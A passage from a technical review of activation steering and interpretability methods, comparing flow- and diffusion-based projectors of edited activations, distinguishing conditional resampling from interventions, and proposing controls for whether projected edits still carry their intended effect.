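| QwQ-32B | 653, 540, 60 | 81.4%, 82.4%, 87.1% | 5,446, 5,072, 4,922 |

FlowSteer's activations were much closer to the target distribution than SEAL's, but its accuracy was only about 1.5 points higher on the two smaller models. On QwQ-32B, nearly all of the gain came from two mathematics contests, where FlowSteer solved five more problems than SEAL out of 30 and three more out of 40. The distances also come from the same set of problems as the training activations, so they may make the flow look better than it is. SEAL can match only the averages of the two sets of activations. A linear map that also matched the spread of each coordinate might achieve much of the same reduction in distance,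 but the table doesn't include one.

The accuracy scores suggest that FlowSteer keeps enough content for the model to continue reasoning. But they are a fairly weak test of what remains in the edited activation, because FlowSteer edits activations only at the tokens between steps, and later tokens can still attend to the earlier calculations.

#### Flow-based activation steering

FLAS learns to move activations so that the model's text expresses a given concept, but it isn't conditional resampling because it never learns which activations are natural. Each training example contains a prompt, a concept and a text that answers the prompt while expressing the concept. FLAS moves the activations through three flow steps, runs the remaining layers, and adjusts the flow to make the example text more probable. Any activation that produces the right text satisfies this objective, even one that uses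 a hidden pathway. An additional loss term makes the flow move activations in different directions for different concepts.

Jin and colleagues used AxBench to test concepts absent from the training data. Scores are the harmonic mean of AxBench's ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, each on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.015 | 1.113 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |
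| HyperSteer (a network that generates steering vectors) | 0.608 | 0.934 |

The gain on the smaller model is substantial. On the larger model, the lead of 0.022 over prompting is too small to rely on, especially since Jin and colleagues took the other scores from earlier papers. AxBench's list of held-out concepts isn't public, so they had to choose their own 100.

The learned flow follows curved paths and moves different tokens in different directions. A one-step version scored 0.837 on the smaller model. Jin and colleagues relate these paths to the idea that natural activations lie on a curved surface, but don't measure the distance to such a surface. A curved path can leave the data manifold as easily as a straight one. When they ran the flow for twice its longest training time, fluency fell to about 0.85 out of 2, so strong edits still damage the text.

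### Conditioning is not intervening

The central objection to conditional resampling is that it answers a different question from an intervention. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, setting the first variable to 2 brings the second to 1.6 on average. Suppose the network's output depends only on the second variable:

y = x₂

Changing only the first variable leaves the output unchanged. If both variables started at zero, conditional resampling raises the output by 1.6 on average, so the first variable falsely appears causal. If the first variable is sentiment and the second is formality, an experimenter might conclude that the network uses sentiment when it uses only formality.

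Resampling can also hide a real cause. If y = x₂ − 0.8x₁, setting x₁ alone to 2 lowers y by 1.6. After resampling, x₂ rises by 1.6 on average and cancels the effect.

The problem is most severe when resampling replaces everything that the later layers receive. The average output is then the network's average output on natural inputs with V = v′. An experimenter could compute that average by selecting those inputs and running the network on them, without editing any activation. It would show only a correlation. Resampling one token at one layer is less extreme, because the later layers still receive other information from the original input.

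Better generative models can't solve this. A perfect model would reproduce the correlation exactly, and so would reproduce the false conclusion as well.

The experimenter can avoid the confusion by also fixing the other variables that affect the output. Holding the second variable at zero gives (2, 0), and the output correctly stays the same, but this is the original, atypical edit. When two variables nearly always change together, natural activations contain little information about what either does alone. To separate their effects, an experimenter has to use an unusual activation or find the rare inputs where one variable changes without the other.

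Comparing several edits can at least locate the effect. If changing only the second variable to 1.6 produces the same output as conditional resampling, and changing only the first has no effect, the second variable is probably responsible. But both single-variable edits break the natural correlation between the variables, so a hidden pathway could affect either result.

### When natural co-variation is the question

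Some claims are about what happens when variables change together as they normally do. For these claims, conditional resampling can be more accurate than an isolated edit. In the balanced circuit of Grant and colleagues,

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, yet raising h₂ alone from 1 to 3 in the activation (1, 1, 1, 1) flipped the class. Resampling with h₃ and h₄ held at 1 would raise h₁ as well and give (3, 3, 1, 1). Then y is still 1 and the class doesn't change, which is the right answer to how h₂ affects decisions on natural inputs.

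The answer changes if h₂ = 3 occurs in the data only when h₃ = h₄ = −1. Resampling must then return (3, 3, −1, −1), the class flips, and h₂ again appears to matter. The result therefore depends on which other variables vary with h₂ in the data, even though the circuit is the same.

Researchers who explain predictions with Shapley values have had the same dispute about input features. A Shapley value is a feature's share of the credit for a prediction. To calculate it, researchers reveal the features one at a time, record how much each changes the expected prediction, and average over all possible orders. At each stage, they have to fill in the unrevealed features, either by sampling values that normally accompany the revealed ones or by sampling independently of them.

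In the example with y = x₂ and input (2, 1.6), conditional draws give x₁ and x₂ a credit of 0.8 each, because whichever comes first raises the expected prediction from 0 to 1.6. Independent draws give x₁ no credit and x₂ all 1.6.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for independent draws. A model's prediction depends only on the inputs it receives, and an experimenter can set each input separately, even if the inputs are correlated in the world. A feature that the model ignores should therefore get no credit. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye and colleagues, 2020) argues for conditional draws. Independent draws can create impossible inputs, and the model's behaviour on these may have little to do with its behaviour on real ones. They can also hide a model's dependence on a sensitive attribute. For example, if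 a lending model uses postcodes instead of ethnicity, independent draws would give ethnicity no credit even if the model's decisions closely followed ethnic lines.

Both arguments carry over to activations, but they support different claims. The later layers of a network compute their output from the activation alone, so the argument of Janzing and colleagues applies to claims about which part of the activation those layers use. The argument of Frye and colleagues applies to questions such as how the network behaves when a text is naturally sad, which conditional resampling can answer.

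For steering, which variables to hold fixed depends on what the developer wants to keep. If cheerful writing is usually informal, a developer who wants ordinary cheerful text may welcome the change in formality. But if the assistant needs to be both cheerful and formal, the developer has to hold formality fixed too, and then relies on the generative model to handle a combination that was rare in its training data.

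## Testing whether the projected activation still carries the intended edit

When a researcher edits an activation to test whether one part of it encodes sentiment, that part must still have its new value after projection, and the later layers must respond to it. Otherwise the experiment does not test that hypothesis, even if the output looks right. A developer who steers a chatbot may care only about the resulting text.

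*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) distinguishes three claims that a successful edit can support. An edit at the end of the network that changes the answer has a direct effect on the output. An edit at an earlier layer that changes behaviour gives the experimenter control, because later computation responds to it. To claim that the edit changed a state the model computes with, the experimenter must also vary what the model does next and check that each result follows from the edited value.

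In the earlier network that adds three numbers, changing the stored sum of the first two from 4 to 9 should make the output 14 when the third number is 5, and 11 when it is 2. An edit that merely makes the network more likely to output 14 would pass only the first test, though it could still be useful to someone who wants that output.

### Six comparisons

Let y be a measure of the output, such as a sentiment score or the log probability of an answer. The effect of an edit after projection is

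effect = y(P(h′)) − y(P(h))

with the same random noise in both terms if the projector P uses noise. Six comparisons help to establish where this effect comes from:

1. **Project an unedited activation.** The difference between y(P(h)) and y(h) is the projector's own effect, which the experimenter must not credit to the edit.
2. **Project a random edit of equal size.** If it changes the output just as much, the direction of the intended edit didn't matter.
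3. **Use a weaker edit without projection.** If it gives the same result, the projector did nothing beyond reducing the steering strength.
4. **Read the variables before and after projection.** Probes for the edited variable and several unedited ones can reveal whether the projector undid the edit or changed something else.
5. **Look for newly active units in later layers.** Any such unit suggests that a hidden pathway remains after projection.
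6. **Repeat the test in other contexts.** This can expose an effect that holds only for the original prompts, or a harmful one that the original prompts don't trigger.

A developer who only wants to control the model can skip the probes and the search for active units. The steering curves for SAE features and personas in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* include the third comparison but not the fourth.

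A random edit can be a misleading control. It lies mostly in directions that natural activations rarely use, so a denoiser may delete it while keeping the intended edit. In that case, the random edit has no effect because the projector removed it. A fairer control is the difference between two unrelated natural activations, rescaled to the length of the intended edit, because it lies in directions along which natural activations vary.

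The choice of unedited variables matters too. When Hinjos and Urcelay corrected protein activations without steering them, the share of leucine rose by 5.9 to 6.7 percentage points and that of valine by 4.0 to 5.7 across three runs that had only the correction in common. Positively charged amino acids fell by 4.0 points and negatively charged ones by 4.4, so the net charge hardly moved. Separate probes for positive and negative charge would have detected this collateral change, but a probe for net charge would have detected almost none of it.

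Probes also need to be independent of the edit and the projector. If the steering vector v comes from a linear probe with weights w, the same probe's reading rises by α(w · v) however atypical the activation becomes. This guarantees a high reading before projection, and a lower one afterwards doesn't necessarily mean that the projector did harm. The projector also shouldn't be trained on the probe's test data. Hinjos and Urcelay drew GLP's training data from a database that contained about 98% of the proteins they used for probing, so they removed those proteins before training.

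Grant and colleagues suggest checking which units switch on. This is simple when inactive units output exactly zero, but in most current language models they don't, so an experimenter has to record each unit's natural range instead. Suppose a layer has 10,000 units, and each unit's threshold is a value it exceeds on 0.1% of ordinary inputs. On average, about ten units will exceed their thresholds on an ordinary input, and the count after an edit is meaningful only when compared with that baseline.

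The circuit that Grant and colleagues use to illustrate dormant changes shows why the context test should be run both before and after projection. With the raw edit, the output switches from class A to class C at a context input of 0.75. With the natural activation A1, which a projection might return, it doesn't switch until 1.25. The results differ only between those values, so tests below 0.75 would miss the benefit of projecting.

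### Telling the outcomes apart

The table compares the projected edit with the projected unedited activation.

| Outcome | Edited variable | Unedited variables | Output | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | New value | Unchanged | Changes as predicted | Other edits of the same size don't have this effect |
| Weakened | Between the old value and the new one | Mostly unchanged | Changes less than predicted | A weaker edit without projection gives the same output |
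| Overwritten | Old value, or a typical value that doesn't depend on the edit | Unchanged, or closer to typical values | Doesn't change | Stronger edits may survive |
| Replaced | Any value | At least one has changed | May change as predicted | Changing only the unedited variables gives the same output |

Whether projection weakens the intended edit or replaces it depends on what the later layers use. In the earlier example of two variables with a correlation of 0.8, denoising turned an edit of (2, 0) into about (1.21, 0.39) on average. If the output equals the first variable, the effect falls from 2 to 1.21, and a weaker edit of (1.21, 0) without projection would have the same effect. If the output equals the second variable, the raw edit has no effect, and the projector causes the entire change of 0.39. If the output is the sum of the two variables, it changes by 1.60, and about a quarter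 of that is collateral change from the second variable.

If activations are clustered, denoising can reverse the edit at most tokens and complete it at the rest, which also gives an average reading between the old value and the new one. Experimenters therefore need to look at individual readings.

### An edit that later layers compute with

Shih and colleagues give an example of a preserved edit. They fine-tuned Alibaba's language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a puzzle with eight states. The model reads a sequence of moves and writes down the state after each one. Part of the state depends only on which moves have occurred, while one other bit depends on their order. The researchers edited the layer 12 activation at the token for this bit so that it encoded the opposite value, but left the written token unchanged.

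If the model computes from the stored value, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% of cases under one set of puzzle rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits with the same number of dimensions. With the same edit but a different next move, the model's answer usually changed to match.

They also copied the stored value from a real occurrence of the opposite state, where the text had continued differently. The model followed the current move in 80% and 90% of cases and the continuation from the source text in the rest, so the copied value worked as a state rather than a ready-made answer. It was also as effective as the constructed edit. Naturally occurring values can therefore carry this edit, and a good projector should be able to preserve it. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B in the same way gave 93% and 94% on the main test.

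A probe can confirm that the new value is still present after projection, but it can't show that later layers use it. In the same experiment, Shih and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen: the original model, one fine-tuned only on final states, and one fine-tuned on every state. A linear probe recovered the bit perfectly from the edited token in all three, because the token itself specifies the bit. But only the model trained on every state used the edited value, while the other two stayed at chance.

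A projector that keeps the directions of greatest variance could also lose an edit's effect while preserving most of its length. Under one set of rules, the leading direction in the edited subspace was not the one the model used. Editing that direction alone failed, but the edit worked once it included the second direction.

Shih and colleagues then steered the same model with a function vector, the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads. This produced the intended next state in 64% of new examples, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But only 6% to 13% of the vector's squared length lay in the subspace that stored the bit. The two interventions could look the same to someone who compared only the answers, but a projector might preserve one and delete the other.

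### Steering that works only at unnatural sizes

In the main steering experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to change present-tense verbs to the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. A correct prompt contained ten examples of the task followed by a new word. A shuffled prompt contained the same words but paired the answers with the wrong questions. The researchers tried to make each model perform its task on the shuffled prompt by changing the last token's activation at block 7 in Qwen and block 8 in Llama.

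The test measures how much each intervention raises the log probability of the right answer relative to a fixed wrong one, averaged over 64 prompts. A score of 1 equals the gain from inserting the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later layer. That gain is almost guaranteed to be large because the insertion includes the last layer, which the model uses to predict the next word.

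| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, all remaining layers | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, full size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Change from shuffled to correct prompt, enlarged | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Average of such changes over other prompts, enlarged | 0.613 | 0.085 |
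| Function vector for another task, same size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, same size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

"Natural size" is the distance between the activations of the shuffled and correct versions of a prompt. Its median was 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The function vectors had lengths of 211 and 20, which are 77 and 26 times those medians. They were effective at full size but did almost nothing when scaled down to natural size. Inserting the correct prompt's activation at one layer achieved less than 2% of the reference gain.

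The controls also gave different results in the two models. In Llama, only the intended vector had a clear effect, so its direction mattered, but in Qwen the vector for a different task worked at least as well as the intended one. If Shih and colleagues had used only a random direction as a control, the Qwen vector would have looked much more specific than it was.

The one-layer result matters most for projection. The correct prompt's activation is natural, because a real prompt produces it, and it comes from the same question with the intended task, so it is close to what an ideal projector should return. But if a projector turned the steered activation into exactly this one, the steering effect would disappear. In these two cases, making the activation typical may be incompatible with keeping its effect.

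One reason may be that the researchers added the function vectors at earlier layers than those of the attention heads the vectors come from. On a correct prompt, these heads haven't yet written their output to the residual stream at block 7 or 8, which could explain why the natural activations differ so little there. A projector trained on that layer might therefore not learn to preserve the vector. Steering and projecting after the heads have written their output might work better, but the experiment doesn't test this.

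The ratios of 77 and 26 compare the vector with the change between two versions of one prompt, so they don't measure how far the steered activations lie from the manifold. Activations from unrelated prompts probably differ by much more, so a projector might leave part of the vector in place. If it kept a tenth, the Qwen vector would still be about eight times the natural change. Shih and colleagues report no results at such intermediate sizes, so their experiment doesn't show whether the effect would survive.

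The one-layer patch also leaves all earlier tokens as they were in the shuffled prompt, so later layers can still use information from the wrong examples. The model could represent the task at other tokens, or across several layers at once. The researchers chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common this pattern is.

Waiting a few layers before projecting may not help. Shih and colleagues also tested adding a function vector at its usual layer and subtracting it at a later one. If the model had quickly turned the vector into a natural representation of the task, the effect would have survived an early subtraction. In all 14 cases, the effect survived only when they subtracted the vector late in the network, from blocks 22 to 24 in Qwen and 18 to 25 in Llama.

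Some other edits work with natural activations, such as the stored bit in the puzzle and steering along a curve fitted to the days of the week. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for a model whose predictions follow distributions with different means. Moving along a curve through the natural activations kept the predictions much closer to the intended distributions than moving in a straight line did. A researcher can check whether natural activations work for a particular edit before training a projector.

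### When projection removes the effect

When an edit stops working after projection, experiments with natural activations can often show whether the edit's effect was an artefact or the projector removed a legitimate one.

Suppose an edit towards sadness loses its effect after projection. The researcher can take an activation from a sad text and insert it at the same layer without projecting it. If the output becomes sad, a natural activation at that layer can produce the effect. The researcher can then project this activation and insert it again. If the effect disappears, the projector is faulty, at least for this purpose.

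A projector can pass that test and still fail on edits. In the four-point circuit, projecting A1 onto the convex hull of class A returns A1 unchanged, so the natural activation keeps its effect. But the projected edit is the midpoint between A1 and A2, which is 0.71 from the nearest natural activation. The raw edit was 0.87 away, so the projection hardly made it more typical. The researcher therefore also has to measure how close the projected edit is to natural activations.

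If it is, the reading of the edited variable helps explain why the effect was lost. If the variable has returned to its old value, the projector overwrote the edit, and the lost effect is not evidence about the mechanism. If the variable still has its new value, the effect of the raw edit probably came from the part of the displacement that the projector removed. In that case, the sad text's activation must have worked through something else that usually accompanies sadness. This conclusion holds only if the probe reads the value that later layers use, and the puzzle experiment shows that it may not.

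The researcher can also change the projector. Denoisers shrink edits towards rare concepts, so one check is to retrain the denoiser on data with more sad text. If the effect returns, the rarity of sad text in the original training data probably helped cause the loss. The effect is more likely to be an artefact if it disappears under several different projectors that all preserve naturally sad activations.

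In the two language tasks, this procedure stops at the first step because the natural activation has no effect at the chosen layer. The steering therefore does not work by recreating the natural activation at that point. If a projector removed the steering effect, the projector would not necessarily be at fault, and the result would not show that the model lacks a natural representation of the task elsewhere.

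### When the projector knows the answer

A projector that receives the intended value can produce the expected output by itself. Suppose a researcher edits what might be the sentiment part of an activation, then passes the result and the label "sad" to a conditional generator. The generator returns an activation typical of sad text, and the model writes something sad. This would happen even if the researcher had edited the wrong part of the activation or left it unchanged.

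Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a related result for interchange interventions. They replace the matrix W of Distributed Alignment Search with an alignment map φ that need not be linear:

h′ = φ⁻¹ [ (I − D) φ(h_target) + D φ(h_source) ]

Sutter and colleagues show that if φ can be any invertible function, then under fairly weak assumptions a suitable φ can make any network appear to implement any algorithm. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every output can be produced by some activation.

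The assumptions suggest why this is possible. If every input has its own activation, the activation identifies the input, so a powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from it and place them in separate coordinates. After the swap, the map can return an activation that makes the network produce the predicted output. The map then implements the algorithm, and the network does little more than supply outputs.

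Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Mary". Their maps reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. They also matched the algorithm to trained models too small to solve the task.

The theorem concerns invertible maps, so it doesn't apply directly to projectors, which send many edited activations to similar natural ones. But any added component can still produce an effect that the experimenter then attributes to the network. This danger is greater for a method like FLAS, which is trained to make the model write the desired text, than for a generator trained only to imitate natural activations, because the generator's training doesn't reward the predicted output.

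Giving the projector a label that conflicts with the edit can show which of them determines the result. For example, the researcher edits the sentiment part of the activation towards "sad" but gives the projector the label "angry". If the text comes out angry, the emotion came from the projector. Two simpler controls use the label "sad", one with no edit and the other with an edit to a part that should be irrelevant. If either works as well as the full procedure, the procedure's success doesn't support the hypothesis about where the network stores sentiment. These tests matter little to a developer who only wants sad text, because using the label is an acceptable way to get it.

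A projector without a label can still make a wrong hypothesis look right if the researcher trains the alignment map through it. The map may learn swaps that are meaningless on their own but that the projector turns into the right activations. The researcher can avoid this by training the map first, freezing it and then adding the projector. The researcher can also repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, where a high score would be a warning.

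Sutter and colleagues found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler as a language model was trained. The complexity a method needs may therefore carry some information about the network, but they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much.

### Flagging atypical edits instead of correcting them

A researcher can also leave the edit alone and record whether it is atypical. This avoids collateral change, since nothing moves the activation after the edit. The *reward-lens* library does this with a fixed limit of 2 on the Mahalanobis distance. The paper describes the method as a partial mitigation and reports no experiments with it.

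That limit is far too low for the models in the paper, whose activations have 4,096 coordinates. If these activations are Gaussian, nearly all natural ones have a distance between 62 and 66, so the library would flag them all if it used the formula as printed.

This would also distort the library's reliability score, which is one minus the share of components whose patches are both flagged and have a large effect. If every component exceeds the distance threshold, the score depends only on how many have a large effect. The library patches 64 components in these models and warns that a run is unreliable when the score is below 0.7, so it would warn whenever 20 or more components had a large effect, even if every patched activation were natural.

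Setting the threshold from held-out natural activations solves this problem, but the test can then miss large edits along a single direction. In the Gaussian case, 99% of natural activations have a distance below about 65.6. An edit of ten standard deviations along one principal direction raises the typical distance only from 64 to 64.8, so the threshold would catch about one such edit in nine. Ordinary variation in the other 4,095 directions hides the change. Measuring the distance along the edited direction separately would reveal it.

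The covariance matrix is also difficult to estimate. Inverting it for 4,096 coordinates requires more than 4,096 activations, unless the researcher adds assumptions. The paper's test set has about 695 pairs of responses per model, so one activation per response would give only about 1,390.

A diffusion model's training loss can be used to detect atypical activations without assuming that activations follow a Gaussian distribution. Hinjos and Urcelay suggest using GLP to detect activations at the boundary of what is typical. Such a detector still needs a threshold set on held-out data, and it may be unreliable where the model's training has gaps.

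Discarding the flagged edits can bias the results, because swaps between similar inputs are more likely to stay typical than swaps between very different ones. An effect could then appear reliable only because the experiment excludes the harder cases. Reporting the results with and without the flagged edits would show how much the conclusion depends on them.
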